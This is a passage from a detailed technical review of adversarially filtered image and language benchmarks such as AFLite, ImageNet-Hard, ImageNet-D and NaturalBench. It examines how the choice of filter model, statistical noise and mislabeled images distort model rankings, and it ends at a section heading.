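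Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a similar argument about language in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Their example is a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but the two together determine it. The task remains learnable if we treat only predictive single inputs as spurious and remove them, but if we also remove every predictive pair, nothing is left to learn. They expect filtering with stronger and stronger models to have the same effect, because a stronger model can predict labels from more complex combinations of inputs, and using some of those combinations is the skill being tested.

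The combination of orange wings, black veins and white spots is a good reason to label an image "monarch". Typical monarchs are predictable to a network that has learned this combination, so AFLite removes them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, but they object to the idea that more filtering is always better.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "spurious", which Schwartz and Stanovsky found researchers define in several ways. Some mean a feature that goes with a label for no good reason, and others mean any feature that stops predicting the label in new settings. An upright pose belongs to the bird, so it could be spurious only in the second sense, if a classifier has learned only what upright chickadees look like and fails when one hangs from a twig. Le Bras and colleagues seem to use this broader meaning,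 since they list usual poses among the biases of ImageNet classifiers. That makes AFLite's choices easier to defend, but removing typical poses then reveals little about whether classifiers rely on backgrounds.

In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about what makes an ImageNet picture predictable. They calculated a score very similar to AFLite's by training 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of the ImageNet training images, and recording how often the networks correctly classified each image that they hadn't trained on. AFLite trains linear classifiers and removes images between rounds, whereas they trained whole networks and removed nothing, so their score is closest to the one AFLite calculates in its first round.

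In many classes, the images with the highest scores were centered close-ups of typical examples. A close-up makes an object easier to see but doesn't indicate its class, since butterflies and birds can both fill the frame. The images with the lowest scores were highly ambiguous, and in many of them the object was barely visible or a viewer could only infer it from the surroundings. If AFLite keeps such images, a model may need to rely on context more in the filtered test than in the original, which is the opposite of the filter's purpose.

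In the datasets that Jiang and colleagues studied, mislabeled images also had low scores, and so did odd versions of familiar things, such as a burning forest or a bottle lying on its side. A benchmark of unusual pictures should contain these odd versions, but a low score doesn't distinguish them from the mislabeled images.

Predictability varies between classes as well. Pictures of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, were very uniform, and pictures of projectiles were very diverse. AFLite ranks all the images together and doesn't limit how many it removes from each class, so it would probably remove far more orchids than projectiles. Part of any drop in accuracy would then come from harder classes making up a larger share of the test images.

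In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran 11 very different models on the ImageNet validation set. They called an image "trivial" if at least 10 models classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least 10 got it wrong. 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. When people saw one image of each kind, they could tell which was easier for a network 81% of the time.

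Eight people then described a sample of the images without label errors. Average model accuracy was 64% on images they said had a clear main category and 37% on images without one. It was 61% on objects presented normally and 34% on those presented very oddly. People can therefore see much of what makes an image easy for models, namely a clear subject shown in an ordinary way. Spurious cues may also contribute. For example, a cow in a pasture is an ordinary presentation, and a classifier that has learned to detect grass will label it easily.

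Removing only the easy images also raises the share of impossible ones. If a filter removed exactly the 46% that are trivial, that share would rise from 11.5% to 21.3%, and the impossible images would lower the score of every such model without helping to tell the models apart. Meding and colleagues recommend removing both the trivial and the impossible images. When they did so, the mistakes of different models overlapped much less than on the full set, and some pairs of models agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Such a test is better at distinguishing existing models, but a future model that could solve some of the impossible images would get no credit for it.

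## Whether the choice of filter model changes the ranking of models

When Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet with AFLite, the ranking of their eight networks stayed the same, but the filter used features from only one network. To test whether a ranking depends on the filter model, researchers have to filter the same data with many models and compare the results. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

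Their study is about language, but it bears on image benchmarks because AFLite works only with the features a model computes, whether these describe sentences or photographs. The problem the study examines also arises in image benchmarks, where the model used to choose the test examples may be one of the models being compared.

### Eighteen filters and four datasets

The 18 models came from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets were SNLI, which Le Bras and colleagues had also filtered, and MNLI, which has the same task. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning.

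Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter evaluation data without training on it. In each round they trained 64 simple classifiers on training examples, then removed every evaluation example that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right. They did not limit how many evaluation examples a round could remove, and in most cases the first round removed more than half.

The researchers used each language model both to filter the data and as one of the models to be ranked. For filtering, they trained the model on a small part of the training data and extracted its features. For ranking, they started again from the same pretrained model and trained it on the full training data. They made three versions of each with different random seeds and averaged the results.

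The models being compared were trained on unfiltered data, so any drop in their scores comes from the test examples. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the ImageNet training images, so a drop in their results could come from either the training or the test images.

Stronger filters generally lowered all the scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% on the examples that the strongest filter kept, where random guessing scores about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filter.

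The weakest models tested were a partial exception, as they did slightly better on three of the datasets when the filter was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb, so a weak filter keeps the examples where these rules fail. A stronger filter gets some of those examples right and removes them.

The ranking of the evaluated models also changed with the filter model. Strong filter models greatly distorted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

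### Bias against the filter model

Models did especially badly on images filtered using the same pretrained model they were built on. Nearly all of them dropped in rank, typically by several places out of 18, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

The effect seen earlier with two equally accurate models persisted here despite separate training, so a benchmark can be unfair to a model that was not directly used in the filtering. Chance alone would not explain the pattern, because it would have moved models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down.

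Phang and colleagues found a similar sign in ANLI, a language dataset for which people wrote examples to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on the examples from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. Examples that are merely too hard should lower a model's score to chance, so a score below chance suggests that the writers had found mistakes particular to RoBERTa-Large.

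### Noise when scores bunch together

Some of the reshuffling may be due to chance rather than bias. Phang and colleagues also point out that a strong filter leaves many examples on which every model is close to guessing. The scores are then so close together that a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p) / n). At 40% accuracy, this is about 0.6 percentage points for the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A and 1.1 points for the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 supervised classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?* get wrong.

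On the hardest version of MNLI, the 18 models scored between roughly 35% and 45%. If their scores were evenly spaced, adjacent models would be about 0.6 points apart. The table shows how often the weaker of two models that far apart would score higher by chance on image sets of the two sizes above.

| Images | Standard error of one score | Weaker model ahead, unrelated errors | Weaker model ahead, error consistency 0.7 |
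|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 0.6 points | 23% | 9% |
| 1,892 | 1.1 points | 35% | 25% |

Error consistency measures how much two models' mistakes overlap. It is 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 if they are identical. Meding and colleagues found values of about 0.7 among small ImageNet networks. Overlap makes a comparison more precise, because images that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Filtering removes many of the images that all models get right, and Meding and colleagues found much less overlap after removing the images that all models got right or all got wrong. The correct value for a filtered test is therefore probably between those in the last two columns.

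Even before filtering, 15 of the 18 models scored between 89.5% and 93.1% on the full SNLI evaluation set, so some were hard to tell apart. On Cosmos QA, the same 15 were spread over almost 30 points, and filtering changed the ranking less. This is consistent with the noise explanation, although a wide spread would also make a moderate bias less likely to change the ranking.

A larger test set reduces noise but not bias. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the filtering with the same pretrained base and different random seeds. If the rankings varied as much between these repeats as between different filter models, noise alone would be enough to explain the changes in ranking. Phang and colleagues had three runs per filter but averaged them and did not report this comparison.

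### Contested labels

Strong filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagree. MNLI and SNLI have five human labels for each evaluation example, and the official label is the majority choice. On MNLI, average agreement was 88.5% before filtering, 87.2% on the examples left by the weakest filter, and 73.2% on those left by the strongest. Agreement was about 91% on examples removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering.

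Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, but in each case the official labels are less dependable. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose one label and 40% another, a panel of five would pick the less popular label 32% of the time. If many of the remaining examples are like this, the ranking depends partly on who happened to be on the panel.

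### The missing experiment on images

Nobody appears to have published the same test for image classifiers, which would use several architectures in turn as the filter and compute rank correlations on the remaining images. The existing evidence is less direct.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* ranks 103 classifiers on two filtered benchmarks. A ResNet-50 came last on a sample of ImageNet-A, behind even AlexNet. CLIP ViT-L/14 came last on ImageNet-Hard, which consists of images that this model fails to classify however they are cropped. The filtering makes both results almost inevitable. It is more useful to know how far the penalty extends to related models.

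The filter model's effect on the ranking doesn't seem to depend on architecture alone. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues retrained from scratch did slightly better than AlexNet on ImageNet-A. But that network shared no weights with the filter models, whereas the models Phang and colleagues tested started from the same weights as their filters. A test closer to theirs would compare several classifiers built on one pretrained image model.

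CLIP, which was used to filter ImageNet-Hard, may have selected images that other image-text models also find hard. On the images the benchmark takes from ImageNet, 22 image-text models scored on average 12.5 points below what their standard accuracy predicts, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?*. However, these models were not trained on ImageNet's labels, while the networks used to make the prediction were, and this difference could matter more on hard images. The same 22 models scored 6.5 points above the prediction on the benchmark's sketches and other images from outside ImageNet, which CLIP had also filtered.

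Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet-A may also be biased, because the dataset was filtered using convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), a ResNet-50 trained with the best recipe found scored 6.3% on ImageNet-A, and a small vision transformer scored 5.9 points higher. The transformer also led by 2.2 points on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of repainted ImageNet pictures that were not selected using any model, so filtering can't explain its whole advantage. Its larger lead on ImageNet-A could come from bias or from filtering that magnifies real differences.

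The small objects in ImageNet-A may also affect how models rank on it. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that raising the input resolution significantly narrowed the gap on ImageNet-A between its improved convolutional networks and a transformer.

AFLite gave the opposite result on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7, which supplied the features for the filter, lost less accuracy from filtering than any of the other seven networks. One possible reason is that all eight networks, having trained on filtered images, had learned to handle the kinds of picture the filter tended to keep.

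There are also reasons to expect less bias with images than with language. Hendrycks and colleagues found that errors carried over between image classifiers more reliably than between the language models they mention. With 1,000 classes, random guessing gives only 0.1% accuracy, which also leaves more room between chance and the scores of good models.

The missing test would require little new computation. *Hard or Mislabeled?* already has predictions from 103 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images. One could use each classifier in turn as the filter, keep the images it gets wrong, rank the other 102 on them, and correlate the rankings.

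The filter would have to be fairly mild, though, to leave enough images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* applied ImageNet-A's strict rule to 10,000 validation images and was left with 861 that annotators could decide on when the filter was AlexNet, 223 when it was a ResNet-50, and 58 when it was a much stronger transformer. With 58 images, the standard error at 40% accuracy is 6.4 percentage points. Keeping every validation image that a ResNet-50 misclassifies on a single central crop leaves more than 11,000, which would be enough.

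### Filtering with several models

Phang and colleagues suggest using a diverse group of filter models to reduce the penalty on any one of them. Adding a third model to the earlier example shows how much this helps. Models A, B and C each miss 2,400 of 10,000 images. Each pair shares 1,800 of these errors, and all three share 1,500.

| Images kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
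| Those A misses | 2,400 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Those both A and B miss | 1,800 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Those A or B misses | 3,000 | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Adding B as a second filter puts A and B on equal terms and reduces C's lead. But C still scores higher, even though all three models are equally accurate on the full set. A model released after the benchmark is finished will have the same advantage as C.

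The filter models must also make different mistakes, and using different architectures doesn't guarantee that they will. Meding and colleagues varied the training of a small ResNet and found that changing the architecture affected the pattern of errors on ImageNet no more than minor hardware randomness did. Several ordinary ImageNet networks may therefore act much like copies of one network.

*ImageNet-D* (2024), which introduces a test set of generated pictures, varies the number of filter models from one to eight. It then tests three models that were not used as filters (a version of CLIP and two multimodal language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4) on the pictures that all the filters got wrong. Their accuracy fell as filters were added, but more slowly after four. This shows that shared failures are hard for other models too, but three scores are little evidence of whether the ranking became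 fairer. The filters may not have been very diverse either, since *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses three versions of CLIP and one ordinary ResNet-50 to reproduce the final selection rule.

Keeping only the images that every filter model misclassifies also increases the noise. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used 66 classifiers to select ImageNet validation images and tested 36 other classifiers on them.

| Filter models that must fail | Images left | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
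|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 28% | 41% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 22% | 35% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 7% | 13% |

The standard error at the average score is between 0.5 and 0.6 points in all three rows, but the best model's lead over the average falls from 13 points to 6. Classifiers are easier to tell apart when the rule keeps images that some of the filter models classify correctly. The images kept by the strictest rule also have the largest share of wrong labels, and correcting those labels can change the ranking again.

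### Weighting examples and leaving models out

Phang and colleagues also suggest weighting examples by how many filters keep them. An example that nine of 18 filters keep might count half as much as one that all 18 keep. A related method is to filter the data separately with each model and average each evaluated model's scores over all the resulting sets. In the example above, A, B and C would each average 17%, which correctly ranks them as equal. A fourth model with the same pattern of errors, but not used as a filter, would average 25%. The method is therefore fair only to the models used as filters. It also requires a separate run of AFLite for every filter, which Phang and colleagues expect would significantly increase the computation required.

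If each model skips the set it filtered, all four models in the example score 25%. However, a strong model's own set is often the hardest for every model, so skipping it would inflate that model's score relative to the others. Comparing two models only on sets that neither of them filtered avoids this problem. Researchers would still have to decide which other models, such as those built on the same pretrained base, are related closely enough that their sets should also be excluded.

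The easiest remedy is to leave the filter model out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it, and recommend testing a wide range of models instead. But the filter is often a model that researchers most want to include. On MNLI, the strongest filter was also the most accurate model tested. On ImageNet-A, the filter was a ResNet-50, the design that Hendrycks and colleagues used to compare training methods. They trained a new ResNet-50 for the comparison, which avoids the penalty for having the same weights as the filter, but a smaller penalty may remain because the two models have a similar design and the same training images.

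None of these changes deals with contested labels, because strong filters of every kind selected examples with low agreement. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels for such examples and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers split. An image benchmark of this kind would need many votes per picture, like the 40 that Engstrom and colleagues collected for ImageNetV2. It would also measure something different from top-1 accuracy, since a classifier could name the most popular class every time and still misjudge how many people would disagree.

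## ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D: images that stronger models fail

By 2023, image-text models such as CLIP recognized most of ImageNet-A, so a harder test needed a stronger filter. For *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) searched seven existing test sets for images that CLIP still gets wrong. A year later, *ImageNet-D* used three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 to filter pictures from an image generator.

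### 324 attempts at each image

A classifier usually sees only the central square of a picture, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. This can make an otherwise ordinary object hard to recognize if it is small or near the edge. Taesiri and colleagues asked how many errors this framing causes. They also suspected that newer classifiers' accuracy comes more from finding the right part of a picture than from describing it better.

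To build ImageNet-Hard, researchers resized each image so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size, they divided the image into a three-by-three grid and cut out a 224-by-224-pixel square around the center of each cell, padding any part of the square that the image didn't fill. This gave 324 versions of each image (36 × 9), from thumbnails to close-ups. A classifier got credit for an image if it named the correct class for at least one version.

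The table shows two of the six classifiers they tested. The last column is the share of images for which 324 independent random guesses would include the correct class.

| Test set | ResNet-50, usual crop | ResNet-50, any of 324 | CLIP ViT-L/14, usual crop | CLIP ViT-L/14, any of 324 | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75% | 96.78% | 75.03% | 96.78% | 28% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21% | 66.68% | 71.28% | 98.45% | 80% |
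| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 35.39% | 68.84% | 87.74% | 99.20% | 80% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.91% | 47.64% | 58.23% | 89.00% | 28% |
| ObjectNet | 36.18% | 76.83% | 66.32% | 93.13% | 94% |

Better framing appears to remove 87% of the ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet, 67% on ImageNet-A, 64% on ObjectNet, 52% on ImageNet-R and 32% on ImageNet-Sketch. Even AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 56.16% to 90.03%. All the ImageNet-trained classifiers misclassified every version of only 0.39% of the ImageNet images. These images were mostly dark or blurred, showed an object in a rare form, contained a visual illusion, or showed several objects.

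However, a classifier with 324 attempts can also hit the correct class by luck. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so random guessing would find the correct class for 80% of images, compared with 66.68% for the ResNet-50. Taesiri and colleagues put the random baseline at 100%, because 324 different guesses would cover every class. The ResNet-50 scores lower because it tends to repeat the same wrong answer on overlapping crops, not because it is worse than guessing. But we can't conclude from its score that two thirds of its failures on ImageNet-A are framing problems.

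*Hard or Mislabeled?* provides a useful control by separating the ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies in the usual crop into those with correct labels and those with wrong ones. At least one of the 324 crops produced the official label for 90% of the correctly labeled images, but also for 78% of the wrongly labeled ones, so the network was often counted as correct for naming something that wasn't in the image.

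There is better evidence that framing matters on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues selected the 36 most useful crops, and the ResNet-50 still scored 55.68% with them, far above their random baseline of 18%. They also enlarged every image and kept only the center, which gives the network a single attempt. This raised the ResNet-50 from almost zero to 14.58%, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, from 9.64% to 24.69%. When Li and colleagues cropped to hand-drawn boxes, the ResNet-50 reached 25.17%, so zooming into the center of every image achieves more than half of that gain.

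Blind zooming works because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the center. When the researchers used crops from only one grid position, the center beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with one to five points on the other sets. The difference on ObjectNet is due to the tall format of phone photographs. A model could therefore improve on either test by learning to focus on the center of the image, without getting better at recognizing unusual objects.

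Networks gain much less from crops when the correct label isn't used to choose them. Taesiri and colleagues tested this with MEMO, a method that makes 16 altered copies of a test image, adjusts the network so that its average prediction over them becomes more confident, and then classifies the original image. With random close-ups as the copies, a standard ResNet-50 reached only 1.31% on ImageNet-A, and the best of three differently trained ResNet-50s rose from 7.97% to 13.61%. Most of the gap between these results and 66.68% therefore comes from using the label to choose the right crop.

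### Building ImageNet-Hard

In the zoom study, ImageNet-A and similar sets were no longer hard for CLIP once the framing was right. Taesiri and colleagues therefore kept only the images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 versions. They searched ImageNet's validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They also added six kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog and impulse noise, to ImageNet images and filtered those the same way.

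This left 13,925 images. The researchers looked through all of them and removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black image labeled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 more as ambiguous. Three students checked every flagged image, and 38 others checked 50 each. An image stayed if all three accepted it, or if two did and so did everyone in the larger group who saw it. This removed 2,280 images, almost three quarters of those flagged.

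The researchers also dropped 370 images from classes that are hard to tell apart by name, such as "tub" and "bathtub", or "projectile" and "missile". The final set has 10,980 images. They estimated from a manual inspection that 14.7% of its labels were unreliable. *Hard or Mislabeled?* later found no correct label for 32% of the images that come from ImageNet. Even by the lower estimate, a perfect classifier might score only about 85%.

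ImageNet-Hard mixes several kinds of difficulty. Of 600 images that *Hard or Mislabeled?* sampled at random, 323 came from ImageNet (some with added corruption), 180 were sketches, 77 came from ObjectNet, and only 20 came from the other three sources. The filter produced this mix because CLIP misclassified every crop for 11% of the sketches but for only 1.6% of ImageNet-A, or about 116 photographs. A classifier's overall score therefore depends heavily on how well it classifies black-and-white drawings.

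### First scores, and scores in 2026

Classifiers choose among all 1,000 classes on ImageNet-Hard and get one attempt per image.

| Classifier | Input size in pixels | ImageNet-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (filter model) | 224 | 1.86% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input | 336 | 2.02% |
| AlexNet | 224 | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 14.74% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 15.60% |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 18.52% |
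| EfficientNet-B7 | 600 | 23.20% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 39.00% |

CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP scores 13 points lower on ImageNet-Hard, as expected, because it was used to select the images. The version of CLIP for larger inputs does almost as badly, although it was not the filter. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as the filter model but was trained on different data, and it scores about as well as the ResNet-50. The penalty on related models therefore seems to depend more on their training than on their architecture.

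Taesiri and colleagues note that classifiers that take larger images tended to do better. But EfficientNet-L2 is also a much larger network and was trained on far more images, so these scores don't isolate the effect of resolution. When the researchers used an image generator to sharpen the pictures and then shrank them again, accuracy fell slightly. Poor image quality could still be a cause, because a generator can't reliably recover missing details.

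They also used a language model, GPT-3.5, to label each of EfficientNet-L2's errors as a common or rare confusion. It labeled 39.4% as common, such as mistaking a bucket for a barrel, and 60.6% as rare, such as mistaking a cloak for a jigsaw puzzle. GPT-3.5 received only the names of the correct and predicted classes, so the labels don't account for pictures that contained both objects.

Scores have risen slowly since then. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the best of 103 public classifiers reached 42.2%, only three points above the best score from 2023. The best score on a sample of ImageNet-A was 91.5%. Part of this gap comes from wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, so the comparison overstates how well ImageNet-Hard has lasted as a challenge.

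Accuracy also varies widely by source, which the average doesn't show. The best classifier on the ImageNet images scored 62.5%. If it also has the best overall score, it gets only about 19% on the rest. Classifiers may score higher on the ImageNet half partly because they were trained on ImageNet labels. The sketches and ObjectNet photographs are a better test of unfamiliar images, although their labels have problems too.

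Researchers also use ImageNet-Hard to compare training methods. *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025), for example, uses it to test ResNet-50s trained on selected parts of a dataset.

### ImageNet-D: benches in swimming pools

Test sets of existing photographs can include only the combinations of object and setting that someone has photographed. *ImageNet-D* instead creates combinations with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. It takes the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet and pairs each one with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Typical descriptions are "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" and "a backpack made of leather". The object named in the description is the image's label.

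They then kept the images that all four filter models misclassified. Graduate students checked these first, then crowd workers did. Ten workers per image said whether they could recognize the intended object and whether the pictured object could be used as that object. The researchers mixed in control images to catch careless workers, and the remaining 679 workers agreed 91% of the time on a sample. The final set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

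The workers knew the label when they judged the picture. People find a ladle in an odd picture more easily when they have been asked to look for one, so the workers' agreement doesn't show how often people would name the object unprompted. The second question also allows objects that could serve a purpose without looking much like typical members of their class.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
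|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 32.34% | 12.64% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67% | 32.70% | 9.27% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 54.87% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA, two options | 79.32% | 76.02% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4, two options | 88.77% | 77.57% | 71.96% |
| LLaVA-1.5, two options | 89.08% | 78.66% | 71.95% |

All of these models do much worse on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, and none of them was used to filter the images. But the multimodal language models had an easier task, because for each picture they only had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 was most confident in. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance overall, and it scored only 36.28% on the pictures that vary the material. LLaVA seems prone to the same errors as CLIP.

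The LLaVA-1.5 result is weaker evidence of shared failures than it appears. According to *NaturalBench* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, so it is closely related to the main filter model. The drop for ViT-L/16 is better evidence that the failures carry over to other models, because that classifier was trained separately on a different kind of data.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* doesn't rank its 103 classifiers on ImageNet-D, so it is unclear whether accuracy there has recovered with newer classifiers, as it did on ImageNet-A.

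### The object, the generator or the filter

ImageNet-D improves on ImageNet-A by also reporting a model's accuracy on the images before filtering. CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the background images, 94.02% of the texture images and 93.75% of the material images, compared with only 74.64% of ImageNet images. Unusual combinations and the generator's style were therefore generally not hard for CLIP. It fails on the final set because filtering selected the few images it got wrong, and some of those may not show the requested object.

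The researchers also applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Models that had taken no part in the filtering did even worse on those:

| Model | Filtered ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA, two options | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4, two options | 65.22% | 71.96% |

So the filter can produce scores this low without any generated images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody cleaned the photographs by hand. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* reran the filter, about 41% of the photographs that remained had wrong labels.

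For classifiers trained only on ImageNet, the generator's style may matter more. The researchers continued training an already trained ResNet-18 on either ImageNet alone or ImageNet plus 111,098 extra images. The extra images were either more ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that the filter models had classified correctly.

| Extra images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
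| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Generated pictures | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The generated pictures added 17.5 points more than extra photographs did on ImageNet-D, but only 1.3 more on ObjectNet, whose photographs also show objects in varied settings. If the network had learned to cope with unfamiliar settings in general, its ObjectNet score should have improved more. It probably learned what this generator's pictures look like, or became familiar with the particular backgrounds and materials that appear in both the training pictures and ImageNet-D. Making the same combinations with a different generator would help separate these explanations.

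Some failures do fit a spurious cue. CLIP labeled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket" and a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". When the researchers used CLIP to search ImageNet for the pictures most similar to an ImageNet-D image, it often returned pictures with the same background, or with an object that belongs in that background. They chose these examples as illustrations and didn't measure how common such errors are.

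Training for other kinds of robustness didn't help. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 10.22% on ImageNet-D, and four versions trained to resist noise, blur or changes in texture scored between 8.75% and 10.09%. The researchers take this as a sign that tests with artificial corruptions miss something important. But a ResNet-50 was one of the models used to filter the images, which could have kept all five scores low.

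### Image questions that models fail

Researchers have since used similar filters for multimodal language models. *NaturalBench* is a set of questions about photographs, built from pairs of captioned images that CLIP and another image-text model, BLIP-2, mix up. A pair becomes a candidate for the test when a model fails to rate both correct combinations of image and caption as more similar than both swapped ones.

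From one photo collection, the researchers gathered about 2,000 pairs that both models got wrong. Human annotators then discarded around 800 of them (40%) because one of the captions could describe both pictures, so the models had not made a clear mistake.

For the remaining pairs, ChatGPT wrote questions that should have different answers for the two pictures. Two annotators then answered each question, and it was kept only if they agreed on the correct answer. This check removed questions such as whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, because the answer was yes for both pictures.

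Each group of questions has two pictures and two questions. The main score counts a group only if all four answers are correct, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero.

| | Single answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |

People outperform o3 by 37 points on the main score but by only 11 on single answers. Most of that difference comes from the scoring rule, because a model that gets each answer right 86.1% of the time independently gets four in a row right 0.861⁴ = 55% of the time. The high human score shows that the cleaned questions are answerable, which nobody has shown in this way for ImageNet-Hard or ImageNet-D. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may be smaller today.

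Many of the errors also come from a bias toward certain answers. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o's threshold for each group so that it had to give each possible answer twice, its main score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The model could often distinguish which picture fitted a question better, yet it gave the same answer for both when asked about each separately. The 75.6% is not a realistic score, because the adjustment uses information about the pairing that a model wouldn't normally have.

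*NaturalBench* is also less circular than ImageNet-Hard, because the models used for filtering matched captions to images, while the tested models answer new questions. A model can fail to match the captions and still answer the questions correctly.

Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues went further in *ZeroBench* (2025). According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they required all the leading models of the time to fail. A test built this way can compare only later models.

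## How many of the surviving images are mislabeled

When a classifier's answer differs from an image's label, either one may be wrong, and adversarial filtering keeps the image in both cases. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo of Meta measured how often the label is wrong. Guo ran hundreds of filters on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two other teams had already relabeled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the images and for 61% of those where 66 classifiers all gave a different answer from the label.

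The work is a single-author preprint, and Guo has not yet released the code or data. AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction. Other researchers could still check the main counts, because they can obtain the classifiers and both relabelings.

### Two relabelings of the same photographs

Guo's main source of correct labels is ReImageNet, the relabeling by Volkov and colleagues. Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in related groups, such as birds, studying the images in each group and writing a working definition of every class. Then they drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They had suggested boxes from a detector and suggested classes from an image-text model, and they could mark a box as "not sure".

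The annotators found ImageNet objects but not the labeled one in 4,150 images, and no ImageNet object in another 1,886. These images make up the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues call incorrect. Guo's figure is lower, at 11.1%, probably because it leaves out the 2% of images with an unsure annotation.

A label counts as wrong here if it names nothing in the picture, or if the object it names is too inconspicuous for the annotators to box. Classifiers tend to miss inconspicuous objects too, so the second criterion could raise the share of wrong labels among the surviving images. The suggestions from models could also raise it. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may nudge annotators, and a nudge toward the classifiers' usual answer would make annotators reject the original label on the images that a filter keeps.

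Guo checked the counts by repeating them with ReaL, a relabeling from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). Beyer's team used six models to suggest classes for each image and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each suggested class was present. This left 3,163 images with no accepted class. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong.

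The two relabelings agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but this figure overstates their consistency because most labels are right and easy to agree on. At least one relabeling marks the label wrong for 9,858 images, but both do so for only 3,008, less than a third. Meding and colleagues cite another estimate of the share of mislabeled images, around 6%, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists one of about 20%. Guo's results are therefore most convincing where they hold under both relabelings.

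### What 66 classifiers leave behind

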